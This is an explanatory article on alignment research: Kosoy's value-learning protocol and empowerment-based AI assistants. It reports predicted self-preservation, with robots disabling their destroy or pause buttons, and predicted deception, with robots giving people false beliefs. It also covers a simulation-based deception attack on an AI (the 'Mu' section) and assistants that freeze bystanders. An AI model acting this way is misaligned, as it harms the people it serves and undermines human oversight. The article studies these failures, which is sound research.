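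Kosoy called her first version, published in 2022, PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) presented a revised version called Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation. A superimitator takes another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals much more successfully than the agent does. An ordinary imitator trained on Ruth's chess would lose its queen to knights as often as she does, while a superimitator would play to win.

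The protocol is an informal sketch of a mathematical specification, and no one can run it. Kosoy wants a model in which researchers could prove that an AI is aligned, given assumptions they could then check one at a time.

### A world that contains the robot

The usual theoretical model of an ideal agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world, interacting with it only through observations and actions.

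This causes trouble because the laws of physics don't specify what a particular camera will see. AIXI also needs a bridge rule, which locates the camera in the universe and translates the states of particles into pixels. Kosoy described one result to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If somebody throws a towel over the robot's camera, the robot might consider the hypothesis that physics works normally until every pixel is black, and that a constant of nature then changes. A physicist would find this absurd, since nothing is special about one camera and one towel, but for an agent like AIXI it is almost as simple as ordinary physics, because "all pixels black" is a very short description of an observation.

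AIXI's utility function also depends only on its own observations. Ruth cares about letters in a drawer that nobody is looking at, and her observations aren't the robot's. An agent like AIXI therefore can't represent that its preferences match hers.

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, replace this picture with hypotheses that describe the whole universe from outside, including the robot. The robot knows its own source code. It searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running, and checks which inputs the code receives there. Those inputs are what it should expect to observe if the hypothesis is true, so it doesn't need a separate bridge rule. (Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.)

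"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of distributions, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. The robot could then have precise beliefs about Ruth's kitchen while leaving open what happens in the rest of the town, which is far too complicated for it to model. Kosoy told Filan that an ordinary Bayesian agent in this position might assume something false about the town and therefore fail to learn the truth about the kitchen.

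### Which programs a universe runs

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and what every program outputs, including programs whose outputs the robot has not yet worked out. Including program outputs allows the robot to consider what the world would be like if some program gave a different output.

The bridge transform uses this to determine which programs a universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a program if changing the program's output would change the physical world.

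Suppose a program in Ruth's thermostat outputs 1 for "heat" or 0 for "don't heat". If the output is 1, the radiator is hot with probability 0.9, and if it is 0, with probability 0.1. Kosoy and Appel prove a limit on the probability that the universe is not running such a program:

$$P(\text{not running}) \le 1 - d(P_0, P_1).$$

Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of the physical states under each output. Their total variation distance $d$ is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no states in common. For the radiator, $d$ is 0.8, so the probability that nothing runs the program is at most 0.2. If the radiator were equally likely to be hot under either output, $d$ would be 0 and the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out.

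They also prove that applying the transform twice gives the same answer as applying it once, and that a more precise hypothesis never gives a less precise answer about computations. Their proofs assume finitely many programs and physical states, and a fixed time limit.

One critic pointed out that the transform can find programs that nobody is running. For example, suppose Ruth's laptop runs a program that outputs 1 if a certain number is prime, and a second program, which no machine runs, outputs 1 if that number is composite. The two outputs are always opposite, so a change in the second implies a change in the first, and therefore in what appears on Ruth's screen. According to the critic, Kosoy accepts that the transform actually finds computations whose results the universe contains information about. The critic thought that excluding the second program would require a substantial change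 to the theory. This matters because the protocol is supposed to find minds that exist, not minds whose behaviour someone could deduce from what exists.

The transform can also show that a universe is running a program but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physical details might reveal the program. This puts a strange restriction on a physicalist agent's preferences, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, running fewer computations can never make things better. A selfish agent has to regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself. Ruth would prefer a world without suffering animals to one with them, but if the suffering is a computation, an agent that obeys the principle can't share her preference.

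Kosoy and Appel admitted that humans seem to have preferences of this kind, and gave several possible explanations, including that something is wrong with the theory. Kosoy later called this by far the biggest issue with the framework. She now reports a seemingly satisfactory solution. A follow-up post, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, is from April 2025.

### From precursors to users

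In PreDCA, an agent is a precursor of the robot if the robot's code would never have run had that agent behaved differently. Ruth is a precursor because she could have left the robot in its box. The engineers who designed the robot are precursors too. The definition also includes her cat, which could have bitten through the power cable, and any distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth.

The definition gives no useful answer if a hypothesis already includes the fact that Ruth switches the robot on, because supposing that she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave Ruth's choice open. She listed possible gaps in the definition of precursors among her main concerns.

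The robot next has to classify the precursors. In 2022 Kosoy imagined a rough classifier that would use each agent's intelligence, its computing power and a simple model of humans from neuroscience, but she had no concrete plan for building one. The robot would then combine the utility functions of all its human precursors. These might include nearly every human who has ever lived, since a different choice by a distant ancestor could have prevented the engineers from being born.

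*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes for simplicity that there is one user and identifies her by cause and effect. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with the user, who can see everything it displays while it watches her through a camera. Each quickly affects what the other observes, and no other agent has such a close connection with the AI so early in its existence. One could measure this connection by supposing that either of them takes a random action and calculating how much information about the action reaches the other.

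The room must not contain any other agents, and the designers have to decide how intelligent a program must be to count as an agent. Kosoy warns that a mistake could produce an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist fails to notice an insect in his machine. For Ruth's robot, the obvious danger is that it would count the cat as one of the agents it should help.

Even if the rule works perfectly, it finds the agent most closely connected to the robot, who may not be the agent the robot ought to serve. For example, a technician who switches the robot on to test it becomes the user. Kosoy leaves extending the rule to groups of people as an exercise for the reader, though she speculates that an AI might itself arrange cooperation among everyone who could have influenced its creation.

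The 2023 version puts the steps together as follows. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI:

1. finds all the agents;
2. identifies the user, and discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one;
3. infers the user's utility function from her policy, as it was before the AI began to influence her.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user.

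Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to Ruth being the user, 0.3 to the technician being the user, and 0.1 to there being no user, a hypothesis it discards. Throwing the letters out is worth 0 to Ruth and 0.8 to the technician, who likes clear surfaces. Leaving them is worth 1 to Ruth and 0.5 to him. Throwing them out scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and leaving them scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the robot leaves them. Kosoy doubts that a simple sum is the best way to combine the possible users' preferences. She suggests adding a step where the possible users bargain, with the policy chosen by the sum as the fallback if they can't agree.

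Under this protocol the robot gains nothing by changing what Ruth wants, because only her earlier preferences count.

### Scoring intelligence and inferring a goal

The most important step is the third, in which the AI infers a utility function from a program. Kosoy begins by measuring how good the program is at pursuing a given utility function $U$. Let $G$ be the program and $G^*$ the policy it follows. If we kept its body and surroundings, written $\lceil G \rceil$, but replaced its policy with one chosen at random, how often would the random policy do at least as well? The intelligence of $G$ relative to $U$ is

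$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G\rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G\rceil, G^{*})\,\big],$$

where $\xi$ determines how likely each random policy is. A program that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has an intelligence of 10. The probability that $U$ is the program's goal is then

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G\rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G\rceil, G^{*})\,\big]} = 2^{\,g(G \mid U) - K(U)}.$$

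A goal is therefore more probable if it has a short description and the program pursues it well. The difference $g - K(U)$ also measures how much the program resembles an agent. A table gets a low score, as does the rock in Ruth's garden.

As a toy case, suppose Ruth chooses 20 times between an action that keeps her letters safe and one that doesn't, and she keeps them safe 18 times. A random policy tosses a coin for each choice, so there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ equally likely policies. Of these, 211 keep the letters safe at least 18 times, which is about one in 5,000 and gives an intelligence of 12.3. The description lengths in the table are invented.

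| Possible goal | Intelligence $g$ | Description length $K(U)$ | $g - K(U)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the letters safe | 12.3 | 8 | 4.3 | 97% |
| Make exactly these 20 choices | 20 | 22 | −2 | 1.3% |
| No preference | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.3% |
| Lose the letters | 0.0 | 8 | −8 | 0.02% |

This is the result most people would want, and the formula treats the two lapses as mistakes.

### The goal of acting exactly like Ruth

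A reader of a summary of PreDCA suggested a counterexample. If the random policy is equally likely to be any sequence of actions, and a person makes more choices than the number of bits needed to describe her brain, the formula would seem to imply that her goal is to act exactly as her brain does.

The toy case shows how this could happen. Suppose Ruth makes 1,000 choices about her letters and gets 900 right. Her intelligence relative to keeping them safe is now about 535, and subtracting 8 leaves 527. But suppose she made all 100 mistakes because she overlooks letters lying under a newspaper. A program of perhaps 30 bits could then reproduce all her choices. Only one random policy in $2^{1000}$ matches them all, so the goal of making exactly those choices scores 1,000 − 30 = 970. That is well above 527, so the robot would conclude that she wants to lose letters under newspapers.

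The result depends on what counts as a random policy. In the toy case, a complicated policy is as likely as a simple one, so matching Ruth exactly appears to take great intelligence. Kosoy and Appel had already proposed making simple policies more likely. With that change, a random policy matches a 30-bit policy with a probability of very roughly $2^{-30}$ instead of $2^{-1000}$, so the intelligence falls from 1,000 to around 30 and the score to around 0.

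*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expresses the same idea without random policies. If a person's policy is $\pi$, the score of a possible goal $U$ is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well by $U$ as $\pi$ does, minus the length of $U$. The person's overall degree of agency is the highest score that any goal achieves:

$$g_0(\pi) = \sup_{U} \Big( \min_{\pi' :\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U) \Big).$$

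The expectations use a fixed prior over possible environments. A fuller version of the measure also infers the person's prior beliefs.

If the goal is to act exactly like Ruth, the shortest policy that does as well as hers is her own, so the first term is $K(\pi)$. The goal contains a description of the same policy, so the second term is also approximately $K(\pi)$, and the score is about 0 or less. This holds however many choices she makes.

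Keeping the letters safe would now also score close to 0, because "always keep the letters safe" is a very short policy. The measure detects a goal only when pursuing it well takes a long program. Chess is a better example if we count only programs fast enough to play a real game. Otherwise, a short program that searches through every possible game would play perfectly. As before, suppose reproducing Ruth's play exactly takes 1,000,000 bits. The other lengths are also invented.

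| Possible goal | Shortest policy that does at least as well as Ruth | Length of the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 200,000 | 1,000 | 199,000 |
| Make exactly the moves Ruth makes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,200 | −200 |
| Lose | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The goal of losing scores badly because a program that resigns at once is better at losing than Ruth is. Kosoy suggests interpreting a policy's agency as the number of bits in its description that help make it an agent. In this example, 199,000 of the 1,000,000 bits do so, and the rest include the ones that describe Ruth's blind spot for knights.

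### The disagreement with Armstrong and Mindermann

Kosoy reads Armstrong and Mindermann as arguing that inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible, and she says she argues the opposite.

Her formula doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about irrational agents, because it judges the length of the goal separately and requires competence. She therefore relies on a rule that no behaviour could confirm, which is that a being's goal is whatever it pursues more skilfully than any simpler policy could. Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably call this a normative assumption, though a very short one. It is still unknown whether it works for people.

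Kosoy also uses more than outward behaviour. In her more developed model, an agent can run programs on an internal computer as well as act on the world, and its policy covers both. She speculates that some of a person's mental life might count as use of this internal computer. If so, Martin's private arguments with himself about smoking would be part of the evidence of his preferences.

It isn't clear that the best-scoring goal is unique either. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, then around any possible history, the two differ only by a scale factor and a constant. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she agreed with a reader that this is false as stated, though she thinks a modified conjecture might be true. For example, if Ruth would never sell her house, we can set the utility of everything that follows a sale to 0, and her policy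 is still ideal. So her choices don't determine what she would think of life after a sale. A robot with far more options than Ruth may need that information.

### Helping someone who makes mistakes

Another problem, specific to superimitation, is that the observer may infer the agent's goal incorrectly. Kosoy expects that an observer could infer a utility function more or less perfectly only from an ideal agent, who needs no help because her policy is already the best possible. A less capable agent could be helped, but errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit.

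The imitator therefore needs an advantage over the original. It could have more actions and observations than Ruth, but then its goal must not refer to its own experiences. If Ruth enjoys reading old letters by the stove, a robot that copied her goal carelessly might arrange to have that experience itself. Kosoy prefers to give the imitator faster computers, which would let it work out things Ruth can't and use them to pursue the same goal.

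Many people object that humans don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that people recognise their irrational behaviour as irrational and often change it when they learn about it. She concludes that noise or limited time and information explain such behaviour better than people's fundamental preferences do. This explanation fits Ruth's chess, since she would thank anyone who pointed out the knight. It is less convincing for Martin, who has known about his problem for years and still smokes.

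Kosoy also replies that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have reasonably definite values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use even though it has no exact position, since nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun. But astronomers know roughly how large their error is, and nobody yet knows this for a person's utility function. Kosoy thinks researchers should start with the simplest model, in which a person is a single agent, and change it only after they understand it well and can see that it is inadequate.

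### Hypotheses designed to deceive

An AI that considers every possible universe will also consider universes in which someone is deceiving it. Kosoy and Appel describe a superintelligent agent, Mu, in a hypothetical universe, who wants to influence ours. Mu runs simulations of everything our AI observes, and the AI can't tell whether it is in the real world or in one of these simulations. Mu can also arrange the simulations so that the AI's observations are very easy to locate, which makes the simulation a simpler hypothesis than the real world. Once the AI is convinced that it is in a simulation, Mu can use this belief to get it to take an irreversible action that benefits Mu.

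The attack depends on bridge rules, so physicalism should make it harder. PreDCA also filters hypotheses by their precursors. Within the hypothesis, Mu could have prevented the AI from existing by not running the simulation, so Mu is a precursor. If the classifier classifies Mu as something other than a human, an animal or a known AI, the AI discards the whole hypothesis.

A critic doubted that this was much progress. The AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, which may include attackers that resemble humans closely enough to pass the classifier. Many other alignment proposals also depend on removing dangerous items from a very large search.

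Kosoy's later defence needs no classifier. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. If Mu simulates everything the robot sees, the simulation must also include Ruth, because the robot is watching her. A physicalist Ruth would then take the possibility of a simulation as seriously as the robot does. The robot would accept only hypotheses that Ruth would also accept given the same evidence.

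This fits Kosoy's preferred definition of alignment, on which an AI is aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. A robot that starts from Ruth's beliefs may still end up knowing far more than she does, because it can learn much more than she can. This answers the objection that she would be better off with a robot whose beliefs are more accurate than hers.

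Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Kosoy acknowledges three reasons it may not apply to people. Mu might need only a crude simulation of Ruth, in which she would not recognise herself. Ruth may also not reason like a physicalist agent, and her initial beliefs may differ from those the designers give the robot. For the first problem, Kosoy suggests having the robot treat crude simulations of the user as the user.

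The same critic worried that a dangerous agent could arise in the shortcuts a real AI would use to search for hypotheses, rather than in a hypothesis itself. Kosoy answered that her AI would not use such shortcuts. Its learning algorithm would need a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it finds the correct hypothesis with high probability.

### What the inferred goal might include

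Supporters of the protocol hope that simplicity will separate people's values from their biases, because a goal that includes every bias should take longer to describe. The critic thought that people's biases might be too numerous and too systematic for this to work. The AI would learn from messy behaviour and might not be able to distinguish values that nearly everyone shares from the quirks of one civilisation.

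The formula partly supports this worry. Adding 10 bits to a goal reduces its probability by a factor of about a thousand, and a lifetime of consistent behaviour could easily outweigh that. A prejudice that someone could state in one sentence, and that a whole society acts on consistently, might therefore become part of the inferred goal. The protocol uses people's whole policy, including what they would do in situations they never meet, so Kosoy could reply that if people would give up the prejudice on learning more, their policy already includes giving it up. But this reply doesn't help with prejudices that no argument would persuade people to give up.

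The critic also mentioned that in Kosoy's theory, the number of times a universe runs a given computation isn't well defined. Many people think that two identical minds in pain are worse than one. A utility function defined over computations might be unable to express that view.

If the AI infers the wrong goal, people may not be able to correct it. Kosoy listed this among the protocol's weaknesses in 2022. Once the AI is confident that it has found its users and their goals, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. She considers corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to accept correction, too unnatural a concept to formalise well. But she suggests adding a weaker safeguard, the "Hippocratic principle", to prevent catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance, and hopes researchers will find good ways to inspect what the AI has inferred.

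### From an uncomputable formula to a machine

No computer can carry out the protocol as Kosoy has written it, because no program can calculate description length in general and the agency measure requires a search through every computable utility function. Even with a few simple hypotheses, finding the best plan quickly becomes unmanageable if some actions are irreversible, as many are in real life.

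Kosoy answers that the protocol specifies what the AI should optimise, not how. In small, simple worlds, practical learning algorithms already come close to ideal behaviour without considering every hypothesis. For the real world, she would need a way to weight hypotheses that favours simple ones, includes realistic models of the world, and still allows efficient planning. Finding one is an open problem. She thinks it plausible that the methods behind today's language models already do something like this, but nobody has a theory that explains how.

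She plans to finish the general theory of agents first. Researchers would then study toy versions of the protocol with unrealistic assumptions, and gradually make the assumptions more realistic. At a later stage, she says, people could conceivably build the system in a utopian scenario, for example if all other work on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years. Engineering a practical system would come after that.

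### The work in 2026

Only a small group works on the theory. Besides Kosoy and Alexander Appel, it includes Gergely Szűcs, who has applied infra-Bayesian physicalism to quantum mechanics, and several researchers whom Kosoy has trained. In a review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that the agenda still has more open problems than competent people to work on them. She was again recruiting researchers to mentor in January 2026, and the paper *Stringological Sequence Prediction I* came out in April.

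Most of the recent results concern learning in general, not the protocol. Kosoy has studied learners that may give several answers at once, and a paper with Appel as first author examines how well an agent can learn when its models contain sets of probability distributions. Such results could eventually provide the efficient learning algorithm that the protocol needs, but none of them shows that the agency measure returns goals that people would recognise as their own. The proofs so far cover the bridge transform in finite settings and some basic properties of the agency measure. The agreement between user and AI is still a conjecture, and no one has yet found a correct way to state that the inferred goal is unique.

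Readers of the agenda disagree about its importance now that AI systems can do some research. One thinks these are the problems automated researchers should be solving. Another thinks the approach is overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with plans that rely on automating alignment research.

One critic hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence. Kosoy, replying for herself and her research group CORAL, said that she hopes to build one based on the protocol or a successor to it, but only under several conditions. The theory must be much more developed. Its assumptions must reduce to a simple core, have convincing consequences, and fit what is known in physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Researchers must also have built smaller models and examined them with tools derived from the theory.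 Finally, waiting for stronger evidence must be impossible because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause.

She added that the group would publicly support a global moratorium that also applied to its own work. Without one, it doesn't promise to wait for academic agreement, which she expects never to come. The last condition means the group would decide under great time pressure, when it would be hardest to judge whether the theory had met the other conditions.

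## Protecting preferences without learning what they are

Kosoy's system has to infer what its user wants before it can help. Some researchers would skip the inference and build a system that preserves people's ability to get what they want, whatever that is. On its first morning, a robot built this way would leave the letters on Ruth's kitchen table, even without knowing that she treasures them, because she can still throw them out later but couldn't get them back if the robot did.

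### Measuring influence over the future

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which is the influence an agent's actions have on its future states. It treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and the state of the world some steps later as the output. Empowerment in state $s$ is the capacity of this channel, the largest number of bits it can carry:

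$$E(s) = \max_{p}\, I(A; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s).$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state it leads to, and $p$ gives a probability to each sequence. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first $H$ is large if many futures are possible, and subtracting the second removes the variety that comes from chance. The distribution $p$ is used only for the calculation, so the agent doesn't have to choose its actions according to it.

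Suppose Ruth stands on a tiled floor and can stay where she is or step in one of four directions. Nothing happens by chance, so her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tiles she can reach.

| Ruth's position | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a large room | 5 tiles, 2.3 bits | 13 tiles, 3.7 bits |
| Corner | 3 tiles, 1.6 bits | 6 tiles, 2.6 bits |
| Corner, with boxes blocking both ways out | 1 tile, 0 bits | 1 tile, 0 bits |

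A robot designed to empower her would move the boxes. If the floor were so slippery that she slid to a random tile whatever she did, her future would be just as varied, but her empowerment would be zero.

### Helping without guessing the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added a person's empowerment to the reward of an AI helper. In their first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see which space the person wanted to reach. They ran 100 trials with random goals and compared this helper with others that inferred the goal from the person's movements.

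| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The helpers that inferred the person's goal failed when they put a block on top of it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new clue, and both got stuck. Raising the person's empowerment was slower but avoided this problem.

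Their second experiment involved 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Each player shared the controls with an AI copilot that couldn't see the flags. Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the researchers roughly approximated it by measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random sequences of actions. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with a copilot trained using this measure, and 17 per cent with one trained only on successful landings. But when the researchers gave the measure too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering and prevented the player from landing, because hovering preserves the choice of where to land.

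In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to widen the choices of another agent, the leader. Their simplest measure counts the states the leader can reach within $n$ steps. Another, which takes less computation, measures only how unpredictable the leader's next move is. Unlike Du and colleagues' method, theirs needs no simulator, because the helper can learn by watching.

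In one grid, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader. In a foraging game, where two agents had to stand on either side of an apple to collect it, the helper was about as useful as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the helpers get feedback on choice at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. The method also worked in a task without movement, where a helper shared out three resources between two consumers with different tastes. Attempts to consume failed 7 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for random sharing and 8 per cent for a helper that knew the consumers' tastes.

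*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant sees only images. It used effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actual behaviour influences the future, rather than how much the best possible behaviour could. In a cramped kitchen, the new assistant helped a simulated cook score 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the cook's reward and 69 for one that moved at random. Because the reward-inferring assistant did worse than random movement, it is a weak baseline in that kitchen. The new assistant's lead over it was smaller in the other two kitchens, at 72 to 60 and 8.4 to 6.0. The cook was a program trained to imitate people, and no real people took part.

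Myers and colleagues also proved that greater effective empowerment guarantees a person more reward on average, given a long enough horizon. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so that Ruth is as likely to care about any one arrangement of her kitchen as about any other. The guarantee therefore covers an average over the preferences Ruth might have, but she actually cares a great deal about a few arrangements and hardly at all about most.

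*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation that another language model can predict well enough, and then stop. It might write the routine lines that open a file, for example, and leave the programmer to decide what to do about missing data. This saves the programmer effort, and the assistant doesn't have to guess what the program is for. But predictable code can matter a great deal, as when most programmers copy the same insecure setting.

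### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals a person could achieve. A goal is a set of states she might want to reach. If $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ from state $s$ if she had that goal, her power in bits is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{2}.$$

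Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. If Ruth can bring about either of two outcomes for certain, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she can aim at any of four outcomes but succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power is 0 bits. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive this form from a few conditions, including that an unreachable goal adds nothing and that power in two unconnected situations adds up. These conditions require an exponent above 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue separately for 2.

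The measure allows for human error, so more options aren't always better. Suppose Ruth chooses from a menu with Boltzmann rationality and $\beta = 2$. With 2 options she has 0.63 bits of power, with 6 she has 1.09, and with 20 she has only 0.65, because she so often picks the wrong one. A robot that maximised the original form of empowerment would offer her as many options as it could.

Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on this measure in a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five runs the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. They also worked out what such a robot would do in other simple situations. It would tend to label its buttons and follow instructions, because people can achieve more when they know how it will respond. It would also ask for confirmation before doing something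 irreversible. In one example, where people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, it would ask twice.

Other predictions are less welcome. The robot would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might even disable its pause button if it considered itself very empowering to people. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach.

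### Agents, abilities and time

A thermostat with two settings that lead to two temperatures has 1 bit of empowerment, so the formula doesn't distinguish agents from other things. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses effective empowerment to estimate how capable AI agents are. A robot that raised any empowerment it found would therefore empower other machines too. Designers have to specify whose empowerment the robot should raise and which events count as that person's actions.

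They also have to decide which abilities matter. Suppose the robot has one free afternoon and can either clear the blocked path to Ruth's garden or move her letters out of a damp cupboard before they rot. If each square metre of the garden counts as a place she might want to reach, clearing the path could add 100 goals, while saving the letters adds one. Dividing the garden into smaller squares would make the path count for even more. Heitzig and Potham avoid treating each state as a goal, partly because the results would depend on how detailed the model is. They prefer to derive the possible goals from what language models have learned about what people generally want. That is sensible, but it brings a rough description of human values back into the system, and that description might miss how much the letters matter to Ruth.

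Effective empowerment has a different problem, because it depends on variation in what people do. If Ruth sits in the same armchair every evening, that choice adds nothing to the measure, even though she could sit anywhere.

A helper can obstruct the leader if it plans over the wrong time span. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, the leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow hallway. When the helper looked only a short way ahead but gave weight to later steps, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have few places to go in a dead end. With a longer horizon, it left the entrance clear. The researchers also tested the method from *AvE* with every horizon from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door in the other grid only with horizons of 2 to 5, and left the hallway clear only with horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids. They attribute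 this to the method's rough substitute for empowerment, which also reflects the helper's own freedom of movement. Even so, choosing the right horizon would have required knowing that the leader wanted the apple.

### Wanting fewer options

Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. Parents have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children.

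Promises are harder still, because the purpose of a promise is to give up options. Suppose Martin wants the robot to lock up his cigarettes on Tuesday and ignore any pleas to open the cupboard. There are two possible goals to count, smoking on Tuesday and not smoking. With the cupboard open, he can certainly smoke, but he has only a 0.3 chance of resisting. If he can also choose a reliable lock, he can achieve either goal for certain.

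| Situation | Sum of squares | Martin's power |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, no lock available | 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 | 0.12 bits |
| Monday, lock available | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Tuesday, cupboard locked | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 bits |
| Tuesday, robot opens the cupboard | 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 | 0.12 bits |

The robot has a good reason to offer the lock on Monday, but on Tuesday it has a reason to open the cupboard. If Martin can foresee this, the offer is worth nothing to him. Heitzig and Potham assume that their robot can sometimes make binding commitments. When it can, it could avoid the problem by giving up in advance the option of opening the cupboard. But because it adds up power over time, the lost options count more against a longer promise.

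The robot might still favour quitting because a healthy Martin could do more in later life. That would be the right action for the wrong reason, since the robot would also withhold cigarettes from a contented smoker. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to give a person the means of self-harm only if it believes the person probably won't use them for that.

### Power at another person's expense

A robot that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with boxes and walls. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the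 share of grids where this happened, out of 100 random layouts per row.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal or built a bottleneck out of boxes. The assistants in the last row could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, and those serving an inferred goal did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. Assistants that raised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculation already assumed that it would move at random.

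The comparison with random behaviour affects these rates. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so doing nothing counted as disempowerment. A person who needed help might agree, but leaving someone trapped is different from freezing them.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

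Heitzig and Potham use a rule that protects people with little power:

$$U = -\Big(\sum_{h} 2^{-W_h}\Big)^{\eta}, \qquad \eta > 1.$$

The exponent $\eta$ discourages the robot from trading power at one time for power at another. Suppose Ruth and Martin each have 1 bit, so the sum in brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the robot takes away Martin's last choice, his term rises to 1 and the sum exceeds 1 however much power Ruth gains, so the robot never makes that trade. But when people have many options, the robot can make up for taking one from Martin by giving two to someone with as many as he has, or five to someone with twice as many.

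This is a reasonable way to share power, but it is a moral choice about fairness, like the choice of how to combine utilities. Goals can also concern other people. If Ruth could lock Martin in his house, keeping him at home would count as one more thing she could achieve, and only Martin's loss of power would count against it.

### What designers avoid and what they still need

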